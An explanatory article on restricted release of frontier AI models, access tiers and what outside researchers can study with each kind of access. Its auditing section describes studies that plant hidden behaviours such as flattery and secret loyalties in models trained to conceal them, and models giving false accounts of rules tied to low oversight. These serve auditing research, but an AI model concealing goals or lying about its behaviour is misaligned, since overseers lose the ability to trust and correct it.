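# Restricted access to frontier AI models and its effects on open science

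## Closed models, open science and the turn to restricted release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that build these models decide who may use them, for what work and at what level of capability. They keep some models in-house, offer some only to customers they have vetted, and sell some to the public with filters that block certain kinds of request.

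These decisions affect scientists because they both study AI models and use them in their work. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited the use of its Claude Fable 5 model for frontier AI development. Fortune (2026) reported sharp pushback from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote that the move made Anthropic look "anti-science". Developers who restrict their models argue that abilities useful to researchers are often useful to attackers too.

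### Models, weights and interfaces

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer or a description into an image. Developers train the model instead of writing its rules by hand. During training, computers adjust an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the program's outputs fit the training data. In a language model, the weights determine how probable each possible next word is after any stretch of text. A further procedure picks a word and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats. Anyone with the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model, inspect its inner calculations and alter it by training it further (fine-tuning). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so most universities depend on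 models made by others.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Outsiders use the model through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send requests to the model on the developer's servers. The API is usually the most useful for research, because a short script can send a model ten thousand questions and save the replies. In every case, outsiders use a service rather than the model directly. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists components that such a service may add to the model: hidden instructions placed before the user's question, filters on the output, web search and hidden reasoning steps. When an answer is surprising, nobody outside the company can tell which component produced it.

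Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. People often call these models "open source", but most of their developers publish neither the training data nor the training code, and Meta releases Llama under a restrictive licence. A fully open model includes both data and code and has no restrictions on use. Michaelov and colleagues list Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM among the most open models they know of. The makers of these models also publish checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), so researchers can follow how an ability develops.

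Developers cannot recall model weights once they are public, and users can train the safeguards out of their own copies. This is one reason companies keep the weights of their best models private; commercial advantage is another. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at several months. Scientists who want the strongest available model must usually use a closed one.

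### Studying a model and working with one

A researcher may study a model itself or use it as a tool to study something else, and access that is ample for one purpose can be useless for the other.

Michaelov and colleagues describe a test of whether language models' predictions reflect what is physically possible. Researchers give the model a passage in which Marissa forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. They then compare the probability the model assigns to "leaves", an odd but workable filling, with the probability it assigns to "water", regardless of which word the model would generate. Anyone with the weights can obtain both probabilities. Closed models typically return only text, and asking a model to state the probabilities does not help, because the figures it writes may not match the ones it computes.

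A mathematician who uses a model as an instrument to find a proof has much less to worry about. Colleagues can check the proof line by line without access to the model, and a correct proof stays correct after the company changes the model or shuts it down. A closed model is therefore enough, provided it is capable of finding the proof.

Some research that uses a model as an instrument is harder to check. If a political scientist has a model sort 50,000 speeches by tone, no reader can confirm the result by looking at it, so the finding depends on how one version of one model behaved. The political scientist then faces the same questions as someone studying the model itself: which version was used, what hidden instructions it had, and whether anyone can run it again.

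Michaelov and colleagues conclude that current closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates models, compares them or explains their behaviour. They accept closed models for generating solutions that others can verify, and for showing that something is possible at all. They base their argument on what a sound inference requires, and did not count how many published findings had failed because model weights were not open. They also make an exception for research on commercial products, which hundreds of millions of people talk to. Researchers studying how those conversations affect people should generally study the products themselves, even if they are closed.

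### The working parts of open science

Open science has four parts. Researchers publish their methods in enough detail for others to follow. They share materials such as data, code and samples. Independent people check the results. Any competent person can take part, whatever their employer, nationality or rank.

The classic statement of the ideals behind this arrangement is a 1942 essay by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, later reprinted as *The Normative Structure of Science*. Merton described four norms. Universalism means that scientists should judge claims by impersonal criteria and keep scientific careers open to talent. Communism, which later writers call communalism, means that findings belong to the whole community and scientists should not keep them secret. Disinterestedness means that scientists should put the work ahead of private advantage, a norm enforced by peer scrutiny.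 Organised scepticism means that they should withhold judgement until the evidence is in.

Scientists hold one another to these standards, but practice has never fully matched them. Industrial laboratories keep secrets, committees ration time on large telescopes, and biologists and computer-security specialists have long argued over whether to publish findings that could obviously be misused. Restriction is not new in science, but a closed model is unusual because a single company owns it and sets the terms for using it, while the people asking for access may be that company's competitors or critics.

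Closed models also fall further short on some of the four parts than on others. Their developers disclose little about design and training data, so outsiders lack most of the methods and materials. Results also become hard to check once a model version changes or disappears. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that closed weights might, for some models, significantly hinder open science. But until 2026, entry stayed largely open to paying users. A doctoral student with a payment card could usually query the same model as a well-funded laboratory.

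### GPT-2 and the first staged release

The best-known early attempt to hold back a language model was OpenAI's limited release of GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights and was trained to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it for misleading news, impersonation and spam, so it published a technical paper and a much smaller version but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

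In May the company adopted staged release, in which it would publish models in order of size and pause after each to look for harm. The smallest had 124 million weights. A version with 355 million followed in May and one with 774 million in August, while four research organisations studied the full model privately. A group at Cornell University tested whether readers believed its output. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists could use it and showed that fine-tuned versions could write propaganda for four ideologies.

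OpenAI published the full model in November. Readers in the Cornell study had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, and the company took the small difference as a reason to release it. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", although it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

This outcome is weak evidence either way. The feared flood of machine-written propaganda did not come, but by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding it could not have prevented much. The engineer Chip Huyen made the same point at the time, but added that the exercise might still be useful as a precedent. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but criticised how it did so, warning in particular that it was risky to hint at dangers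 without backing them up. Researchers had to wait nine months before anyone could download the weights.

### From open sale to Claude Mythos Preview

Few companies copied the method. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the standard practice instead became to test a model before launch, add safeguards, report the tests and risks in a document called a system card, and then release the model. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API and ChatGPT to the general public, and Meta gave out the weights of its LLaMA models. Anyone could usually buy access to the best model, though there were exceptions such as Google's Flamingo, which outsiders could not use.

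Developers also released less information about their models over the same years. Early language models such as BERT and T5 were primarily scientific artefacts, but their successors were products sold by companies that had to consider their competitors. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and its contemporary Jurassic-1 that has let researchers obtain the probability of any word they choose, which the test with Marissa's sweater requires.

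On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model and its best, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It gave the model to eleven outside partners for defensive security work and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The eleven partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, but no university. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model without offering the model commercially.

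Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model had produced two. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair such flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. It said it eventually aimed to deploy models of this class widely and safely, and by October 2026 it had opened a programme with three tiers of access for vetted security professionals.

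Anthropic had better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019, because other people can confirm a software flaw. The maintainers of OpenBSD, for example, patched the flaw in their software. Claims about the model itself were harder to test because outsiders could not study it. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* objected that Anthropic had not disclosed how often Mythos Preview raised false alarms, so outsiders could not tell whether the published successes were typical. The security company Aisle had meanwhile reproduced many of those successes with smaller, public models.

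The same essay pointed out a problem with the list of partners. Most of them make widely used software, which is also the software best represented in a language model's training data. Most specialists in medical devices or industrial control systems, who might have guided the model through less familiar code, lacked access. The essay called for funded access for academic and civil-society researchers rather than general release.

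OpenAI followed within about a week with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a security model for vetted users only. The restrictions soon reached biology too: CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice of an article in TIME magazine, names GPT-Rosalind alongside Mythos and gives misuse in biological research as one of the worries. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, at Georgetown University.)

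In May 2026, for the article *Too dangerous to release*, Nature asked specialists where restricted release was heading. Helen Toner, CSET's interim executive director and a former OpenAI board member, said she expected "the first in a series rather than a one-off". Vasilios Mavroudis, an AI-safety researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, agreed. He explained the case for giving defenders a head start, which is that attackers look for the same flaws and could benefit first if both sides had equal access. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought Mythos seemed to be a "big deal". Nature noted, however, that researchers without access would find it hard to judge whether all of Anthropic's fears were well founded.

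The feature described the long-standing argument that transparency helps research by letting scientists study and build on one another's algorithms. It also raised the possibility that the makers of the most advanced models might not release them widely at all. Toner said that if governments class powerful AI as a dual-use technology, one with both military and civilian applications, they may add controls like those on defence-related goods. Such controls could limit who gets to use the most powerful software.

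These were informed expectations from about a month after the event, and nobody had yet measured an effect on research. The effect is unlikely to be uniform. A number theorist without access to the strongest model loses a tool, but may be able to manage with a slightly weaker one. Someone who studies the inner workings of models would have gained little from general sale, since customers never received the weights. But a security researcher who wants to measure how often Mythos Preview raises false alarms cannot do so without access to it. The dispute over restricted access is therefore about which restrictions hinder which research, and when the harm a restriction prevents is great enough to justify the hindrance.

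## Kinds of access and the research each one allows

"Access to a model" can mean at least eight things, and a company can grant some while withholding the rest, so a restriction hinders only the studies that need what it removes. The table pairs each kind of access with a question researchers cannot answer without it. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, usually a short word or part of a longer one. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes from a prompt to produce the next token.

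| Kind of access | What the researcher gets | A question that needs it | Why the study fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling answers | Replies to prompts, which a script can collect in bulk | How often does the model give false medical advice? | A handful of chats cannot establish a rate |
| Token probabilities | The chance the model gives to each possible next token | Does the model give a rare disease any weight when it names a common one? | An answer with a chance of one in 100,000 may never appear in the replies |
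| Full reasoning text | Everything the model writes before its final answer | Did the model fail a test through lack of ability, or did it hold back? | Both produce the same wrong answer |
| Fine-tuning | A version of the model trained further on the researcher's examples | Can a few harmful examples undo the safety training? | Prompts leave the weights as they were |
| Internal activations | The intermediate numbers, and a way to change them | Does the model use a user's politics in forming its answer? | Replies show the outcome but not the process |
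| Weights | The model itself, on the researcher's own machines | Do the safeguards survive every change a determined owner could make? | The developer decides which experiments its servers will run |
| Training data | The text the model learned from, or a way to search it | Did the model solve this problem or remember the solution? | A correct answer looks the same either way |
| A fixed version | The same model for as long as the study and its checks last | Does last year's finding still hold? | A new result may simply come from a new model |

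Holding the weights, with the hardware to run them, gives a researcher every kind of access in the table except the training data.

### Structured access and the release gradient

After GPT-2, developers mostly debated which information about a model to publish. Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that this framing overlooked that a model is also a tool. Structured access lets people use the tool through a controlled interaction, without giving them enough information to rebuild it. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model, or building their own, to escape those limits.

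Shevlane's example of the older approach is DialoGPT, a chatbot from researchers at Microsoft. They worried about offensive replies, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could not get replies from the chatbot unless they found substitute code online, which made it fully usable. Partial disclosure could not separate good uses from bad ones. A company that instead runs the model as a service can watch how people use it and withdraw a feature that turns out to be harmful.

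Modification controls often prevent exactly what researchers want to do. Shevlane proposed that developers let academics remotely run interpretability tests (tests of how a model works inside) on a private model. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggests special logins that give researchers deeper access than commercial users have. In both proposals, the model stays on the developer's servers.

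Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face mapped the range of options in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. The gradient has six levels:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system.
2. Staged: the developer releases it in steps.
3. Hosted: people use it through a website or app.
4. API: their programs can send it requests.
5. Downloadable: they can run the weights themselves.
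6. Fully open: they also get the data, code and other components.

Solaiman placed generative systems from 2018 to 2022 on this scale and found that large companies had moved towards the closed end after GPT-2. Language models with fewer than six billion weights generally stayed nearer the open end. Solaiman also distinguishes the model from two groups of components: training data and evaluation results, which help outsiders analyse risks, and training code, configuration settings and records of the training run, which help them replicate the model.

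Solaiman acknowledged that a single scale cannot show everything that matters to a researcher. Two APIs are at the same level even if one returns token probabilities and the other returns only text. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes releasing a component from giving people access to it, which also depends on resources, ease of use and usefulness. If a downloadable model is too large for any computer at a university, researchers there cannot study it even though it has been released.

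### What outside researchers asked for

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) recorded how research teams had accessed the models they used in 66 AI safety papers published since 2020. In 32 papers, the team or its organisation had built the model. Another 22 used open-source models, six used an API and six combined several kinds of access.

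The type of access used differed sharply between fields. Of the six papers that used only an API, five evaluated models' behaviour. None of the 25 papers on interpretability or the 19 on alignment (making models behave as their users or developers intend) used only an API. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning. Company researchers mostly studied their companies' models, while academics tended to use open ones.

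The search began with papers from five AI developers and research organisations, so it probably overstates the share of work done in-house. Counting published papers also misses abandoned projects, so Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all primarily academics, said that access had helped determine which projects they pursued. One recalled "entire projects that we might have done" with better access. Another wanted to study how models respond to fine-tuning but could not do the project without fine-tuning access.

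Eight interviewees complained about missing information. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who explained a model's odd behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it with human feedback. After publication, credible sources told the author that the developer had not, which made the explanation irrelevant. Ordinary APIs worked better for researchers who evaluated behaviour, although a doctoral student said that collecting enough replies for statistical significance could get expensive.

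Bucknall and Trager recommended dedicated research APIs that would offer token probabilities, fine-tuning, stable versions, clear information about each model, and families of models that differ in one respect, such as size. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also called for clear versioning and a structured access programme for researchers.

Commercial APIs have since become more restrictive on several of these points. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, said in July 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning models did not support token probabilities or temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are. Claude Fable 5 does not accept a temperature setting either, according to *Day 0 Support*, a guide from LiteLLM, which makes software that connects programs to AI models.

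Reasoning text is now largely hidden as well. According to Anthropic's developer page *Thinking*, customers can get a summary of a Claude model's reasoning, written by a different model, but no setting returns the original. Anthropic gives preventing misuse as a reason. On several models, requests that try to elicit the reasoning in the answer may be refused. OpenAI also offers summaries of its models' reasoning and withholds the raw text. A summary may be enough for a programmer looking for a mistake, but it is a poor substitute in a study of whether written reasoning matches what a model does, because it may omit the evidence the study needs.

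OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* says the company is also winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. Under OpenAI's timeline, remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. The software company Tessl quotes an email in which OpenAI explained the decision by saying that newer models follow instructions much better than earlier ones. That may well be enough for a business that used fine-tuning to format invoices, but it doesn't help researchers who study what fine-tuning does to a model.

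Developers' own staff do not face the same limits. A forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, calls the difference between what insiders and outsiders can use the "model access gap" and warns that it may grow.

### Black-box and white-box access

Much of the argument about depth of access comes from auditing, in which outsiders test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) borrows its terms from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access lets the auditor fine-tune the model and inspect its weights, its activations and its gradients, which measure how a small change in one part of the system would change the result. Outside-the-box access covers documents,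 source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

Black-box testing can prove that a failure exists by finding an input that causes it, but it can't prove that there are no failures, because there are too many possible inputs to try. Auditors with access to a model's gradients can search for harmful inputs far more efficiently, since the gradients indicate which changes to an input bring a failure closer. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open-source models, then tried those attacks on the closed ones.

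Casper and colleagues drew on existing literature and ran no new experiment. To protect trade secrets, they proposed "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any analysis on the developer's servers but not copy the weights. Designing such a service is an open research problem, because some combinations of the model's internal values would let a user reconstruct the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for black-box testing, which works on a model of any design and measures the behaviour that users will meet. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and considers when auditors need more. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, but it makes auditors responsible for explaining what the extra access is for.

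Later papers use the same box terms but assign different kinds of access to them. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access and reserve white-box access for fine-tuning with a training objective the evaluator chooses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access. An announcement that an auditor had "grey-box access" therefore leaves unclear whether the auditor could fine-tune the model, so it is clearer to name the specific kinds of access.

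Charnock and colleagues also treat information and time as separate from access to the model. Their three levels run from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. On time, they cite the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. External evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests but usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that went wrong, which limits how much use they can make of deep access.

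### Experiments on the value of internal access

By 2026 researchers had begun to measure how much internal access helps. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic or its fellowship programme, planted hidden behaviours in 56 versions of an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B. These behaviours included flattering users and holding a secret geopolitical loyalty. The team also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model, using one additional tool at a time, and submitted ten guesses about what was hidden.

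With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many fragments of raw text, which the model under investigation continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations did less well. They helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and been trained less strongly to conceal it, raising average success on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%.

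These results suggest that examining a model's internals doesn't always work better than questioning it. But the most successful black-box tools did much more than a closed model's customers can do. One of the top three, which scored 51.6%, relied on prefilling, in which the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from them. A prefilled request to Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. An outside auditor who cites AuditBench as evidence that black-box access is enough would first need to check whether the available API permits the same methods.

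In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether the value of internal access depends on how well a model explains itself. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as one that depended on whether oversight was low and logging was off. Some models learned to state their true rule, some learned to state a false one confidently, and some learned no explanation. An AI predictor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to forecast the rest.

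When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the explanations were missing or false, gradient-based methods improved the forecasts by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several popular ways of reading activations gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also prove that internal evidence can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the mutual information between that evidence and the model's answer, given everything the researcher already knows. If the model's explanation already reveals the rule, I is zero and the internal evidence cannot improve accuracy.

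The benefit also varies with the behaviour being investigated. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), all three internal tools helped an auditor find a planted racial bias, but one of them, steering, lowered the recovery score by 0.21 when the planted bias was about age. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results from planted behaviours may not carry over to those that arise naturally.

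This evidence suggests that internal access helps modestly, mostly when a model's own account of its behavior is missing or untrustworthy. These are the cases that worry auditors most. Current tools may not show how useful future ones will be, and researchers can improve them only on models whose internals they can access. Both AuditBench and *Pando* depended on open weights.

### Research-grade access and three test cases

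Access is research-grade when it is strong, deep and stable enough for researchers to answer a stated question and for others to check the answer. It is strong if the model is capable of whatever the study is about, deep if it includes the kinds of access the method requires, and stable if the model stays the same until the work and the checks are finished. Whether an API is research-grade therefore depends on the question. This definition is close to what Bucknall and Trager call "minimally sufficient access", but it also requires that other people can check the answer.

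A persuasion experiment might test whether a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 changes people's views on a tax more than a leaflet does. Researchers assign participants at random to the model or the leaflet and survey them before and after. They need the model's replies, control over its instructions and a version that stays fixed for a few weeks, but they don't need its activations or hidden reasoning.

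The API is expensive by the standards of such services, at $10 per million tokens that the model reads and $50 per million that it writes. If 3,000 people each hold a conversation in which the model reads 25,000 tokens and writes 10,000, including hidden reasoning, which is also billed, the total cost is $2,250. That may well be less than the participants' pay. Other researchers can check the analysis from the transcripts and survey answers, but they can repeat the experiment on new people only if the company keeps the same version of the model available.

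A small change in the question can make the same API inadequate. If the researchers ask how persuasive a political party could make the model by training it on successful conversations, they need fine-tuning. Some experiments that need only sampling can also be difficult, such as changing an early message in a conversation to see how the rest would have gone. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*, editing earlier turns invalidates the reasoning that follows them. For newer accounts, the request fails unless the customer agrees to drop that reasoning, so the experiment changes both the message and the reasoning available to the model.

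An interpretability study needs access to the model's internal activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model registers a user's politics and tailors its answers to them, which is close to an example that Casper and colleagues discuss. They first record the activations while the model reads messages from conservative and liberal users, then train a simple classifier to predict each user's group from the activations alone. If the classifier fails, that is evidence that the model does not tailor its answers in this way, though a better classifier might succeed. If it works, the researchers still have to show that the model uses the information, so they alter the activations to erase the difference between the groups and see whether the answers change.

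An API that returns only text supports none of these steps, however much a researcher spends. More replies give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves, but they contain no activations. De facto white-box access would be deep enough, as would an open-weight model on a university server, but the open model may be too weak. One interviewee told Bucknall and Trager that a 20-billion-weight open model had difficulty keeping track of what the labels x and y stood for, while GPT-4 had no trouble. It made little sense to search the weaker model for the mechanism behind an ability it barely had. Open models have improved greatly since 2023, but the same problem remains for any ability that only the newest closed models have.

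The third case is an attempt to reproduce a training method. A company reports that a new method makes models better at long proofs, and an outside group wants to check the claim. Sampling the finished model can confirm that it writes good proofs but not that the method is the reason, because the company may have changed the data or the size of the model at the same time. Researchers quoted by Bucknall and Trager had this problem when they tried to measure the effect of training models to follow instructions. They left OpenAI's InstructGPT and GPT-3 out of one comparison because they could not tell whether that training was the only difference between the two models.

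To test the method, the group needs the components that Solaiman lists for replication, such as the training code and settings, along with the data, a comparable starting model and enough computing power. It could then run the test without contacting the company's servers. Even access to the weights of the finished model would not be enough to do this.

AuditBench comes close to meeting this standard. Sheshadri and colleagues published their models, training data and code, and they started from a model that anyone can download, so outsiders can repeat the training and check what the data does to a model. But the team produced many of the training conversations with a version of Claude Sonnet that lacks the usual safety training and is unavailable to ordinary customers, so outsiders cannot generate the data again in the same way.

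## Tiers of access, in which users get different strengths of one model

Under tiered access, a developer offers users different strengths of a model, or different safeguards on it, depending on who they are. As a small example, the AuditBench team could use a version of Claude Sonnet that ordinary customers could not.

A tier can differ from the one below it in the model, the safeguards or the timing, and most programmes combine these differences. In April 2026 Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software, while everyone else had a weaker model. A developer can also sell everyone the same model but remove some of the safeguards for users it trusts. Or it can let some users start earlier, as OpenAI did with the four research organisations that studied the full GPT-2 before its release.

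### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model with the same weights. They differ in that Fable 5 has additional classifiers, separate AI systems that flag requests in restricted categories. By 11 June these covered four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and frontier AI development. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice, a process Anthropic calls fallback.

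If a mathematician asks Fable 5 for help with a lemma, no classifier flags the request, so the answer should be as good as one from Mythos 5. If a security analyst asks Fable 5 to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, the answer comes from Opus 4.8. An analyst at a Glasswing partner can send the same request to Mythos 5 and get its answer. But that analyst could not use Mythos 5 to design a biological virus, because Anthropic lifted only the cyber safeguards for Glasswing partners. For selected biologists, it planned to lift only the biology safeguards.

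How much Fable 5's users lose depends on their field. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions the model performed about as well as Mythos 5. But that figure is an average over all customers. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, so a virologist would usually have received answers from the weaker model. In Anthropic's hacking tests, which blocked flagged requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress.

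Other scientists may hardly notice the difference. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the November version of Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, and the November version of Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. That gap of 0.7 points is well within the noise, since Anthropic had put the standard error at 3.5 to 4.5 points when it ran the test in September.

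Anthropic has also moved the line between the two tiers since June. Its September announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, says that customers may now use Fable to search for software flaws, although requests to write attacks that exploit them still go to an Opus model. The biology classifiers had also come to flag 85% fewer harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology, which helped students and patients more than laboratories. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported in August that questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional research or drug development.

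By November, the safeguards applied to a user could matter more than which model they used. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, while Mythos 5.1 had scored 61.7%. Opus 5.5 was also slightly ahead in protein design, at 82.6% to 79.1%. A trusted user of the cheaper model could therefore do more in these fields than a trusted user of the best model could two months earlier.

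### Project Glasswing after April

Glasswing had about 50 members until 2 June, when Anthropic added about 150 more, in over fifteen countries. The new members included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying Anthropic to let them in.

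Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* listed providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software, and safety testers as the next groups to get priority. An academic who maintained a widely used software library had a plausible case for admission, but an academic who wanted to study Mythos Preview for its own sake had a much weaker case unless the study counted as safety testing.

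Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic itself found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. More than 33,000 of these had been rated critical or high severity by October. The partners' figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The count is evidence that a restricted programme can produce a lot of defensive work, but it doesn't measure how many more flaws a wider group would have found or how many attacks a wider release would have caused.

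On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program. The programme's older version gave vetted security teams reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models but no access to Mythos.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set up three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models. The tiers differ in how much security work the safeguards allow. In the table, an exploit is code that uses a flaw to attack a system.

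| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit; an individual's approval covers one person | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attempts to break into systems, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer |
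| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

A security academic with no product to defend can qualify for the Defense tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has universities apply as organisations but lets a researcher apply alone with photo ID and a description of the work. Members may normally work only on their own organisation's systems, but the rules also allow independent research that ends in coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports a flaw privately so the owner can fix it before publication. How much experience an applicant needs is less clear. Claims Journal describes eligible researchers as those "with a record of reported vulnerabilities", which would exclude many doctoral students, but Anthropic's rules list individual researchers without that condition.

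The Defense tier allows a study that was impossible in April. Critics of Mythos Preview wanted to know how often it raised false alarms. A researcher in this tier could run Mythos 5.2 on a set of programs and check every flaw it reports. The result would apply only to the newer model, since the programme begins with Mythos 5.1. The researcher would also have to allow for interruptions, because Anthropic warns that its classifiers still block some permitted work.

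Academics have a much harder time getting approval for work on exploits. A university group that wanted to measure how quickly Mythos 5.2 can turn published flaws into working attacks would need the Red Team tier, which covers exploit development and is closed to individuals. The rules list the evidence required from four kinds of applicant: a company's in-house attack team, an established testing firm, a smaller testing firm and a government team. A university research group doesn't fit any of these well. It might apply as an in-house team, but it would then need proof of the university's security programme and confirmation that someone with authority over each target had approved the test in advance. The tier also requires background checks and organisation-controlled devices, which could be awkward for a laboratory whose students use their own laptops.

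Hardly any academics could enter the Specialized tier. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test systems such as flight software or interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier.

In November Anthropic added Mythos 5.2 to the programme. From 15 December the Defense tier will require stronger login security and stop accepting long-lived API keys, the passwords that programs use to send requests. A laboratory that uses scripts to collect answers will have to change how they log in.

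On 8 October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects free security scans by its strongest models (Anthropic, 2026). An academic who maintains such a project can receive reports of flaws without joining any tier. The scans help repair software, but the academic can't choose the prompts or run an experiment on the model.

### Trusted access for biology

Biologists waited longer for access than security teams did. In June Anthropic promised to admit a small number of researchers from organisations doing "fundamental and translational research" (translational research turns discoveries into treatments). By late summer it had enrolled the first participants in what it now called the Life Sciences Verification Program. In September R&D World described the programme as invitation-only and limited to selected US organisations. On 9 November Anthropic said in *Introducing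 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it had recently expanded the programme and that organisations could apply.

This programme suits academics better than the cyber one because people can join to do research, without needing to have something to defend. A university laboratory that designs proteins fits the description of applicants Anthropic gave in June. The access covers professional research and development in the life sciences, and all the model's other safeguards stay on.

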